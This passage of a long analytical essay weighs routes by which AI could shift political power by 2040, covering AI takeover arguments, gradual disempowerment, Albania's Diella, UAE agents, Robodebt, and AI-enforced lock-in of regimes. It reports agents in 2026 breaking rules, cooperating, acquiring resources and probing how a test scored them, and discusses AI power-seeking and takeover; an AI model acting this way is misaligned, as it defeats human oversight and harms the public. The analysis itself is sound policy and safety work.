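In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) go further in their account of the summer, describing swarms of agents that chose leaders, pressured one another, acquired resources and investigated their own mortality. They have argued for years that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and they see the incidents as a sign that this danger is getting closer.

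A sceptic can accept all of this and still think the two missing pieces are most of what a takeover requires. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, and an agent that achieves such a narrow aim may have no reason to pursue anything else. The agents were also working on hacking tasks, in a setting that rewarded this kind of persistence. Humans found out within days, contained the agents and paused some of OpenAI's training. Breaking into a company is also very different from governing a country, which involves holding territory, supplying cities and surviving the response of several armies.

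Christiano would answer that future agents will be much more capable, so the next incident may be harder to contain. This is fair, but his argument then depends more on his forecast of rapid progress than on the incidents. The events of July are strong evidence that agents will break rules and cooperate to achieve their goals without being told to. They are weaker evidence about whether agents would seek lasting power, and little evidence about whether agents could beat a government.

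Even people who share many of Christiano's worries disagree about the timing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz considers losing human control of the future during 2027 realistic but unlikely. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline, but he also thinks dismissing the possibility is clearly a mistake.

AI systems might try to seize power well before they could succeed. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training can give models a tendency to seek power for its own sake. Models may also be excellent at tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a step serves a larger plan. Such a model could take dangerous actions as part of a takeover attempt that had no plausible chance of working. People who expect AI not to rebel until it can win are assuming better judgement than these systems may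 have.

A failed attempt to seize power could kill people. It would also be a warning, and how governments responded could matter more than the attempt itself. Suppose rogue AI agents shut down a country's payment system for a week. The president could bring in independent inspectors and require several suppliers for every critical system. Or the president could ask for emergency powers and exclusive use of one company's most obedient model, and frightened voters might well agree.

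## Gradual routes: how the public could lose control without a coup

The public could lose control of its government without anyone overthrowing it. Elections would still take place on time and ministers would keep their offices, but the government would depend less and less on anything voters did. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this possibility, and its argument does not require a sudden leap in AI capability.

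### Why states and markets serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though with terrible exceptions. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The less obvious reason is that these systems have never been able to run without people. Businesses need people as both workers and customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

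Governments need people too. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator's secret police may turn on him if he does too much harm to the families they come from.

| What people supply | What it gives them | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Work and taxes | A state that invests in schools and skills | Tax on the profits of AI companies |
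| Service as soldiers and police | Limits on what rulers dare to order | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance |
| Judgement in offices and courts | Law that people apply with some discretion | AI that drafts, interprets and applies rules |
| Acceptance of the government | Concessions to prevent unrest | AI that predicts protests and stops them early |

Competition then rewards whoever replaces people with AI. A company whose managers check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide. AI workers can run all night, and a company can copy a good one for the price of the computing power. Expectations speed this up. If students and employers think AI will soon do a job, they stop paying for the training, and before long there are fewer people who could do the job if the AI had to be turned off.

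This step is weaker for governments than for companies, because a tax office has no rival that can put it out of business. Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on competition between states, which affects armies and economic policy most. In a benefits office, the pressure is more likely to come from a tight budget or a long queue, and ministers can resist that pressure if voters want them to.

### How one loss leads to another

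Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may not restrain the market, and public opinion may not restrain either, because influence among the three can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes.

The remedy for one loss can cause another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income. Families can pay their bills again, but the people who used to fund the state now live on its payments, which gives the state leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because people's economic security now depends on their keeping control of the government.

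Their argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas used to need human followers, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such a creed going even if it harmed people. Their best example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and it is evidence that a pattern can spread through AI systems, but not that AI could take over human culture.

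Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and the process could even end in human extinction. A forecast for 2040 mostly concerns the relative kind, which is harder to notice because life may be getting better.

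### Oligarchy behind working elections

Ball (2026) makes a version of the same argument in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the post that launched the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team in August 2026. He gives it as his own view, not the company's. He cites David Hume's observation that rulers have only public opinion to support them, and warns that AI may make this false. He says people could lose their power while the routine of voting continues.

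Ball wants enough centres of power that none can dominate the rest. He does not want to spread AI as widely as possible, because a world in which any individual could easily harm thousands of people would also be badly balanced. He also wants every high-stakes action by an AI system to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. Traceability would stop a ministry from blaming its software, but it would do less to prevent a minister from accepting responsibility for decisions he does not understand.

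Kulveit and colleagues worry that in the end nobody will be in charge, while Rose Hadshar worries more that a small group will be. In the scenario she describes in her interview with 80,000 Hours, oligarchs influence elections long before polling day. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with help from AI systems. Large technology companies run these systems, which favour candidates the companies like. Voters then choose freely, but only among people the companies have already accepted.

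Hadshar points out that rulers can lock workers up but cannot take their ability to work and give it to someone else. That ability gives ordinary people bargaining power, but it loses its value once AI does the work more cheaply. AI also makes money more powerful, because a billionaire who today has to find, persuade and manage 10,000 analysts could, with good AI, just buy more computing power. In her written profile for 80,000 Hours, she adds that AI may advance so quickly that elections come too rarely to matter.

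She also told 80,000 Hours that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never improved beyond its current level. Her account therefore depends on AI eventually doing most human work, and it deserves less weight from anyone who doubts this will happen by 2040.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. He said Diella would award all public tenders and make them free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions, and that Diella would process data and give fast answers.

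The modest description of Diella has been closer to the truth. In November 2026, more than a year after the appointment, Rama said the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella is supposed to oversee the writing of technical specifications and the evaluation of bids, while people still make the decisions.

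In October 2026, the Constitutional Court rejected a petition from thirty-nine opposition members of parliament to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* reports that the judges found that Diella is a platform without legal personality, that it does not belong to the cabinet, and that whoever holds a legal power remains responsible for everything done with it through AI. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*, the judges also said that public bodies using AI need a clear legal basis, human oversight, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data.

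ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the court rejected the petition because it lacked jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition had chosen. The court did not rule that the appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a person who can bear political and legal responsibility.

Legal power therefore stayed with Albania's officials. The more realistic danger is that automation moves power from many officials to the few who control the software. Diella came from the agency that runs the state's digital infrastructure. Within months, anti-corruption prosecutors had put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders, El País reports. The alleged rigging was done by people, but an official who set the rules for a system that handled every tender could rig far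 more of them. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition politician, has warned that such a system could become a black box that centralises power.

### The Emirati programmes

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet created an office that would use AI to help draft and review laws, and officials hoped it would make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. The government also announced that an AI system would join the cabinet in January 2026 as a non-voting adviser.

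In April 2026 the UAE government set a target of delivering half of its services within two years through AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). He also said speed of adoption would be one measure of the government's performance. By May he was saying that AI already helped design policies and support decisions, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid reviews plan for half of UAE government services* (2026).

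Officials later used a more cautious slogan, "Human leads, AI enables", at an August workshop on extending the programme to strategy and policy, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In November the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform for ministries' AI agents, with 17 partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. Seven months after the first announcement, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) still gave the deadline as two years.

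Even at the deadline, it will be hard to judge whether the target has been met. Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at an Emirati finance company, told Computer Weekly (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*) that 50 per cent was achievable if it included services in which AI only assists. He thought problems of trust and accountability still limited full autonomy in complex areas. If the country is reported to have met its target in 2028, forecasters would still need to know how many decisions no person reviewed.

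The UAE's rulers and ministers keep the legal power to decide. The Federal National Council can advise them but not overrule them, and the rulers appoint half of its members. Emiratis therefore have no final say that AI could take away. AI could instead make the rulers less dependent on their officials, and nobody outside the government could effectively object. The government will use its own assessments to decide how fast to expand the programme, so an error that saves it money could go uncorrected for a long time.

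### Two failures that people reversed

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no advanced AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their tax records to find overpayments. Tax records covered a whole year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the software divided the annual figure by 26.

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, $26,000 in total, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software would spread her income evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight, and flag her as having worked while claiming. She would then receive a demand for money she did not owe, and it would be up to her to disprove the debt.

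Ministers and officials kept the legal power to raise debts, but the system sent many notices that no official had checked. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful. Tribunal members ruled against individual debts from 2017, but the department neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. It ended only after legal aid lawyers took a case to the Federal Court and the government conceded in November 2019 that the debt was unlawful. The scheme had wrongly claimed over A$1.7 billion from roughly 430,000 people.

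In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded all of the money back. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to pick out risky applications, and the model's inputs included nationality. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but wasn't told why they had scored highly, so the official had little to check. The software was only part of the problem, because the authority also applied the law very harshly, and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019.

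A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and a few journalists spent years uncovering the scandal. The government resigned over it in January 2021. The prime minister's party won the election two months later, so parliament and the press did more to correct the error than voters did.

| Case | Who kept the legal power to decide | Who noticed and corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
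| Diella | The prime minister and procurement officials | Opposition politicians and the court examined Diella's legal status; prosecutors are investigating the agency behind it |
| Emirati programmes | Rulers and ministers | Mainly the government itself |
| Robodebt | Ministers and benefits officials | Recipients, legal aid lawyers, tribunal members and the Federal Court |
| Dutch benefits scandal | Tax officials | Parents, their lawyer, journalists and members of parliament |

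In both Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, people outside the responsible offices forced the government to stop. That is encouraging, but each correction took years, even though the Australian error could be explained with basic arithmetic. The two cases are also a biased sample, because an automated error becomes a famous scandal only if somebody finds it.

### What people would let AI decide

Some voters might welcome the change. A 2019 survey by IE University in Spain found that about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In its 2021 survey, 51 per cent said they would replace some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures do not show that support doubled. Opinion also varied widely by country, with about two-thirds of Spanish respondents supporting the 2021 proposal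 and about the same share of British respondents opposing it.

The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about seven in ten Americans wanted AI to have at least a small role in searching for benefit fraud, while far fewer wanted it to help decide how to govern the country. Automated searches for benefit fraud have already gone wrong in Australia and the Netherlands.

All of these surveys came before the AI incidents of 2026, and respondents asked about a hypothetical algorithm may mainly be expressing a low opinion of politicians. Rama presented Diella as a cure for corruption, and similar offers will probably be most popular in countries where people trust their officials least. Those countries also tend to have the weakest courts and auditors to check what the AI does.

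### Three branch points

Human review can become a formality without any change in the law. A low rate of rejected recommendations could mean that the AI is excellent or that reviewers have stopped reading. Better evidence is whether reviewers know why the system made a recommendation and have time to disagree with it. The Dutch officials did not know the reasons, and Emirati officials may not have the time if their superiors judge them on how fast they adopt AI. This branch point could come well before 2040, since it requires only software that people find convenient.

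State revenue could also come to depend much less on wages. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue. Suppose taxes on AI profits triple a government's revenue while the amount it collects from workers stays the same. The workers' share falls from a half to a sixth, although nobody has become poorer. If AI could keep companies running during a general strike, the strike would threaten a sixth of the government's revenue instead of half.

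Wages may be a misleading warning sign. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete. The share of revenue that comes from workers is therefore a better indicator than wage levels.

Opting out of AI systems could become impractical for individuals and governments. Albania plans to let Diella assemble each company's documents from more than 40 public registers, which would save honest businesses a lot of trouble. If Albania then stopped accepting paper documents, a company with an error in its digital file might have no other way to bid. A government also loses its alternative when it dismisses the staff who know the old procedures and puts every ministry on one platform. It could test how dependent it has become by running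 one office without AI for a week each year.

### Objections

One objection is that voters can still use their leverage before they lose it. They could press governments to tax AI profits, distribute the money as citizens' dividends, and require human officials for certain decisions. Even OpenAI proposed in April 2026 to shift taxation from labour towards capital and corporate income, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*.

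This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the decline is automatic, but voters may feel richest in the years when they most need to act. Shifting the tax burden onto AI companies is also a problem, because a state that depends on their taxes needs them more than it needs its workers. And if a law is passed in 2028, someone must still be willing and able to enforce it in 2038.

Norway is a common counterexample to the claim that governments answer to their citizens because they need citizens' taxes. It has earned enormous sums from oil and gas since the 1970s, and its oil fund pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget, yet it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Political scientists disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross has found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries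 over many decades and found no sign that oil wealth made them more authoritarian.

Norway shows that a state can stay accountable while it collects a lot of money from something other than work. But Norway was a stable democracy with strong courts before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices, serve in its army and pay most of its taxes. Oil has made the government only a little less dependent on people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about states losing nearly all of that dependence. Norway's experience is a reason to expect established democracies to hold out longer, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen to them once machines could also do the work of soldiers and officials.

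Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the more basic objection that gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, because they include feedback that speeds the decline and leave out feedback that would slow it. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs might strike or vote for radical parties years before it does. Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a social singularity, meaning a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not the AI arrives. He expects the future to split into different paths, reverse course and change suddenly.

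The record so far supports him. In Australia and the Netherlands, the harm led people to resist, and their resistance ended it. He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and organise, and suggest AI could help police stop protests before they grow. But they say little about what happens when people fight back and partly succeed.

Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show who would win the conflicts that interrupt it. Early unrest could bring lasting protections while the government still needs the protesters. It could also frighten a government into automating its police sooner, which would make the sudden routes more likely. The argument about leverage still holds, so the timing of a conflict matters a great deal. A general strike that would close the ports and tax offices in 2029 might close neither by 2039.

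## Judging whether such rule could be permanent

No ruler has yet built a government that nobody living under it could change. Anyone who thinks AI will make this possible has to explain what caused earlier regimes to end and how AI would remove each of those causes.

### How autocracies have ended

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) traces the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by its rules, often unwritten, about which group supplies the leaders and who can influence them. By this definition, Iran had two regimes in that period, the Shah's monarchy and the clerical government that replaced it in 1979. The clerical regime continued when Khomeini died and Khamenei succeeded him.

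Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

A forecaster therefore has to say whether "permanent" describes a ruler, a regime or autocracy in general. Geddes and colleagues found that treating every change of leader as a change of regime makes autocracies look about 50 per cent less stable than they are, while counting only transitions to democracy as regime changes makes regimes seem to survive twice as long as they do. A country can stay autocratic for a century without being locked in if its people can still bring down a government, as Iranians did in the revolution of 1979, when one autocracy directly replaced another.

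The data set covers 280 regimes over 4,587 country-years. If all of them had ended within the period, their average chance of ending would have been about 6 per cent a year. Many were still in power in 2010, so the true rate was lower, and 4 per cent is a reasonable round number for illustration.

In the 1960s and 1970s, almost half of the autocrats who lost office fell to military coups, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. In the decade to 2012 the figure was under 10 per cent, partly because there were fewer military governments. The share who fell to revolts had risen since the Cold War from 4 to 12 per cent. Democracy followed 45 per cent of successful revolts but only 10 per cent of successful coups, so AI that helped police stop revolts would prevent the kind of exit from power that most often leads to democracy.

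### Caplan on succession

The economist Bryan Caplan studied the most extreme autocracies in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). His main question was whether totalitarian regimes ended quickly because such regimes always will or because of bad luck. He had already asked this in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005).

Hitler lost power because he lost a war, and Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao did rule for life. Their successors loosened the system. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng in effect privatised farming, and Gorbachev began reforms he could not contain. Caplan thinks the new leaders made these changes because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing so many lives and so much wealth. He rejects the idea that economic failure forced them to,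 because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes did not last mainly because freer countries existed alongside them. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea did, but it would then fall behind its rivals, who might eventually be able to remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals and so would not face this choice, which is why Caplan considers a move towards world government the greatest political danger.

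Caplan thought better surveillance would do little to make totalitarian rule permanent. Totalitarian states already kept their citizens in fear, and cameras would not expose a party official who hid his doubts. Caplan worried more about technology that could read officials' minds or prolong a dictator's life.

His history shows that successors soften regimes more often than they end them. China became less totalitarian after Mao, but the same party still governs it. A ruler's death may also matter less in ordinary dictatorships. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggested that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, since most lose power in some other way before old age kills them. Death becomes the main threat only to rulers who, like Stalin and Mao, have already dealt with the other threats to their power.

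### The arithmetic of permanence

If a regime has the same chance p of ending each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. The rates below are illustrative.

| Yearly chance of ending | Survives 15 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 54 per cent | 2 per cent | Practically zero |
| 1 per cent | 86 per cent | 37 per cent | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.07 per cent | 99 per cent | 93 per cent | 50 per cent |

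If a ruler used AI to cut the regime's yearly risk of falling from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, its chance of lasting 15 years would rise from about even to six in seven, but it would still almost certainly fall within 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk nearly 60 times lower than the original 4 per cent. Evidence that AI strengthens autocrats is therefore not enough to show that it makes their rule permanent.

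Forecasters' uncertainty about the true rate matters more than the exact figures. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new regime is locked in and a 90 per cent chance that it is an ordinary autocracy with a 4 per cent risk of falling each year. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about 10 per cent, nearly all from the possibility that it is locked in. If the regime survives its first 15 years, the chance that it is locked in rises only to 17 per cent, because more than half of ordinary autocracies would have survived too.

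Even half a century in power does not prove that a regime is permanent. The Assad family ruled Syria for more than 50 years with a feared secret police, but rebels overthrew the government in less than two weeks in late 2024. Soldiers abandoned their posts, and the government's foreign allies did not save it.

### *AGI and Lock-in*

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that a regime that uses AI could differ in kind from past regimes. They assume AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and argue that people could use it to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for at least millions of years.

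**Preserving the goal.** A written constitution leaves gaps that later readers may fill differently. A stored AI mind that understood what the founders wanted could rule on cases they never imagined, and the institution could restart the same mind 1,000 years later. Keeping several copies would protect it from damage. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of corruption, the chance that most copies are corrupt is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. If the copies were kept in many places, some would also survive a local fire or earthquake.

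A perfect record of a goal does not guarantee that AI systems will keep pursuing it. The systems must learn about the world to do their jobs, and what they learn could change their aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly returning systems to a tested state and having less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. For a major decision, the institution could restart several copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and let them discuss the answer. If an argument kept unsettling the copies, the institution could keep them from hearing it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

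Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, named Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969 and assured Spaniards that he had secured his regime's future. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos supported a transition to democracy, and Spain held free elections in 1977. If Franco had put the army and police under the control of AI systems that followed a stored record of his wishes, the new king might have had no one to carry out his reforms.

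This step requires alignment, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier alignment problem than today's developers do. The institution could manage with AI of roughly human ability, and it could use slow, expensive methods because no competitor would overtake it.

The last step, preventing disruption, assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. It could then stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. A natural disaster would have to strike the whole planet to destroy every copy. On this account, the main remaining threat is an alien civilisation.

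Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and last steps solid. They are less sure about the second, because they can't rule out every way an AI system's aims might drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society that accepted complete stagnation could avoid most sources of change.

Their claims are mainly about what is feasible, and they say much less about what is likely. They don't claim that anyone could build such an institution as soon as AGI exists, or that people would want one. They accept that almost nobody might choose to create something they could never change later, but they also leave open that values could become fixed without much deliberate effort.

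The table matches the usual causes of collapse with the mechanisms that could remove them.

| Cause of collapse | Example | How AI might remove it | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | Spain after Franco | AI enforces the founder's goal, or medicine stops ageing | AI whose aims do not drift |
| Elite splits | Argentina, 1966–73, when coups toppled two of the regime's three leaders | AI replaces officers and officials | No faction can redirect the AI |
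| Revolt | Iran, 1979 | Automated surveillance and weapons | Machines that run without the public's help |
| Foreign defeat | Germany, 1945 | World government or an overwhelming military lead | No rival of similar strength |
| Economic failure | Indonesia, 1998 | AI does the work, or stagnation carries no penalty | Reliable production and no faster-growing rival |
| Changing values | Soviet officials who lost faith | The institution restricts new ideas and technologies | Control over what people and AI systems learn |

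Finnveden and colleagues discuss all of these except economic failure, whose importance is disputed. Caplan plays it down. An influential study by Adam Przeworski and others found that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships, but Geddes and colleagues argue that it measured unbroken periods of autocracy. It would have missed any crisis that replaced one autocracy with another.

Ruling out foreign defeat is the hardest condition in the table to meet before 2040, because it requires someone to have already won the contest for global power. A regime in one country could use the first two steps and still lose a war.

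But a regime would not have to solve all these problems at once. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to prepare to stay secure for a few centuries. Suppose its yearly risk of falling starts at 4 per cent and halves every ten years. It would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving 15 years, compared with 54 per cent for an ordinary autocracy. The two regimes could therefore look nearly the same in 2040, even though the first would have about a 44 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely because its later risks become so small.

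### AI surveillance and regime survival

Data can partly show whether AI already lowers the risk of collapse. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China, using records of government contracts and local unrest since the early 2010s. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI. Places that had bought more then had less unrest, even in weather that usually brought protesters out. The companies that won the contracts also produced more new software for both government and commercial customers, so repression and innovation supported each other.

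This is good evidence that surveillance reduces local protest. It doesn't show that the Chinese government would otherwise have fallen, and the technology predates today's AI agents. The evidence also doesn't cover doubters within the party, whom Caplan considered the real threat.

In a second 2023 study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same team found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. The importers' institutions tended to get worse at the same time, but the imports may not have caused the decline, because governments may buy cameras when they are already planning a crackdown.

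*The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) examined 91 dictatorships between 2000 and 2017, 37 of which collapsed. Those that survived used more digital repression on average, which includes censorship and social media monitoring. Rich, well-organised governments can carry out more of this repression, but they may also survive for other reasons.

Surveillance has also failed to prevent large protests. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions despite the surveillance cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the police also tracked down some of the protesters. The public could still force a change of policy, but the protests came nowhere near bringing down the government.

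A forecaster can reasonably lower the estimated risk of revolt in states with advanced surveillance. None of these studies measures how large the reduction should be, and none comes close to supporting a yearly risk as low as 0.07 per cent.

### How an automated regime could still fall

Critics of the permanence argument need only show that an automated regime would always face some risk of collapse, not that it would be fragile. If that risk never dropped below half a per cent a year, the regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years would be less than 1 per cent.

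**False information.** *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, who then chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence. Their bad advice leads to disasters such as Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. AI could weaken this effect, because a machine might be both loyal and competent, but it would still depend on what people told it. In 1958 Chinese officials reported enormous harvests because reporting honest figures was dangerous, and an AI system that relied on their reports would have overestimated the harvest too. A ruler can now check harvests by satellite, but not whether a general means what he says. A ruler who rewards his AI for pleasing answers may also train it to flatter him.

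**Distrust within the elite.** Svolik (2012) distinguishes between two threats to dictators, one from the public and one from the elites who share power with them. Automating an army takes years, and its generals can see that they are losing their leverage, so they have a reason to act while soldiers still obey them. If the ruler gets through this period, the elite could be much smaller, but he will still have to worry about the few people who control the passwords, data centres and repairs. He can divide control among several of them so that none can take over alone, but then he needs their cooperation.

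**Rival states.** Caplan discussed an early version of the AI argument with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that a breakthrough might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan thought other countries would obtain the technology too soon for that to work. If AI research becomes largely automatic, even a short lead could give a country a much larger advantage than he assumed. Rivals also don't always remove a regime they dislike. North Korea's has lasted since 1948 with the help of a powerful neighbour and, later, nuclear weapons.

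Backup copies of a model protect a regime's goal only if they fail independently, but a trick that fools one copy will probably fool them all. If the chance of someone finding such a trick is one in 1,000 each year, the chance of it happening within 1,000 years is 63 per cent, however many copies there are. The regime could use several different models, but they might disagree about what its founder wanted.

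A ruler has to decide whether he can amend the goal that his AI enforces. If he can, the system's stability depends on him, and someone could persuade or threaten him into changing the goal. If he can't, he has to live under a government that will ignore him. Many rulers would presumably keep the power to amend, and might pass it to their heirs. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan argues that later generations of dictators are usually much milder, because stable regimes attract cautious opportunists more than fanatics.

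The last of these objections fails if a ruler hands power to an AI system that nobody can amend. The objection about shared faults then matters more, because a flaw in the AI might be the only way its rule could end.

### Estimates of stable totalitarianism

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a rough estimate of about 0.3 per cent for the chance of stable totalitarianism in the next century. It multiplies a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds.

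The last number matters most, and 80,000 Hours says it could be much higher or lower. If it were 50 per cent, the total would be about 3 per cent. The estimate is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so it would become less accurate if people took it as a reason to relax.

The 5 per cent calculation also assumes a decisive advantage over rivals, which a regime may not need to rule a single country permanently. 80,000 Hours lists several routes to stable totalitarianism, including one in which a large country entrenches its rule at home with technology it has bought, copied or stolen. An estimate for permanent rule in a single country should therefore be higher, although such a regime would remain exposed to foreign pressure.

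Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. The 80,000 Hours estimate would add up to about 3 per cent if it applied to each of ten centuries, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Caplan's conditional estimates are more useful than his overall figure. His probability falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. These are personal judgements from before modern AI, but in them the survival of independent rivals matters far more than any other condition he considers.

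In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events this century could have effects that last as long as civilisation does, even though those events could have gone differently. The mechanisms he discusses include AI-enforced institutions, human immortality, and a global concentration of power. They could preserve a democratic constitution as well as a dictatorship. An arrangement might also last because the people in charge never want to change it, but that would count as lock-in only if everyone else had lost the means to overrule them.

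## Routes to democratised control of AI

The public could keep control of AI until 2040 if governments agree to hold back its development, or if power stays spread among so many people and institutions that nobody can take all of it. Supporters of both routes often promise to "democratise" AI, which may mean giving people access to the technology, a voice in its rules or a share of the wealth it creates. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others.

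### Access, voice and wealth

Wide access to good AI models lets a town council check a supplier's claims and an opposition party find out where the budget went. That makes it harder for anyone to rule by knowing more than everyone else, but it doesn't give the council or the party the power to forbid anything. People without a vote can use excellent AI to understand what their government is doing to them, but they still have no formal say in it.

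A public with political influence over AI can ban a system, license it or change its aims. But a legislature with no capable AI of its own has to rely on what companies tell it, and its laws only have effect as long as officials and machines carry them out.

Sharing the wealth from AI could keep people out of poverty if AI takes most jobs, though they would then depend on whoever sets the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised full payments. The legislature never gave him everything he asked for, but voting gave Alaskans a way to contest the cut that people with a dividend and no vote would lack.

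These aims can also conflict. Voters may decide to restrict access to a dangerous model. A government that funds its dividend by taxing AI profits may prefer a few very profitable companies to many competing companies with lower profits.

### Decentralisation without rules

CFG's scenario of slow AI progress has two endings, "A Bright Winter" and "Decentralised Mayhem". In both, smaller, cheaper models run locally and suit particular languages and communities. In "A Bright Winter", decentralised AI brings resilience, trust and wide access.

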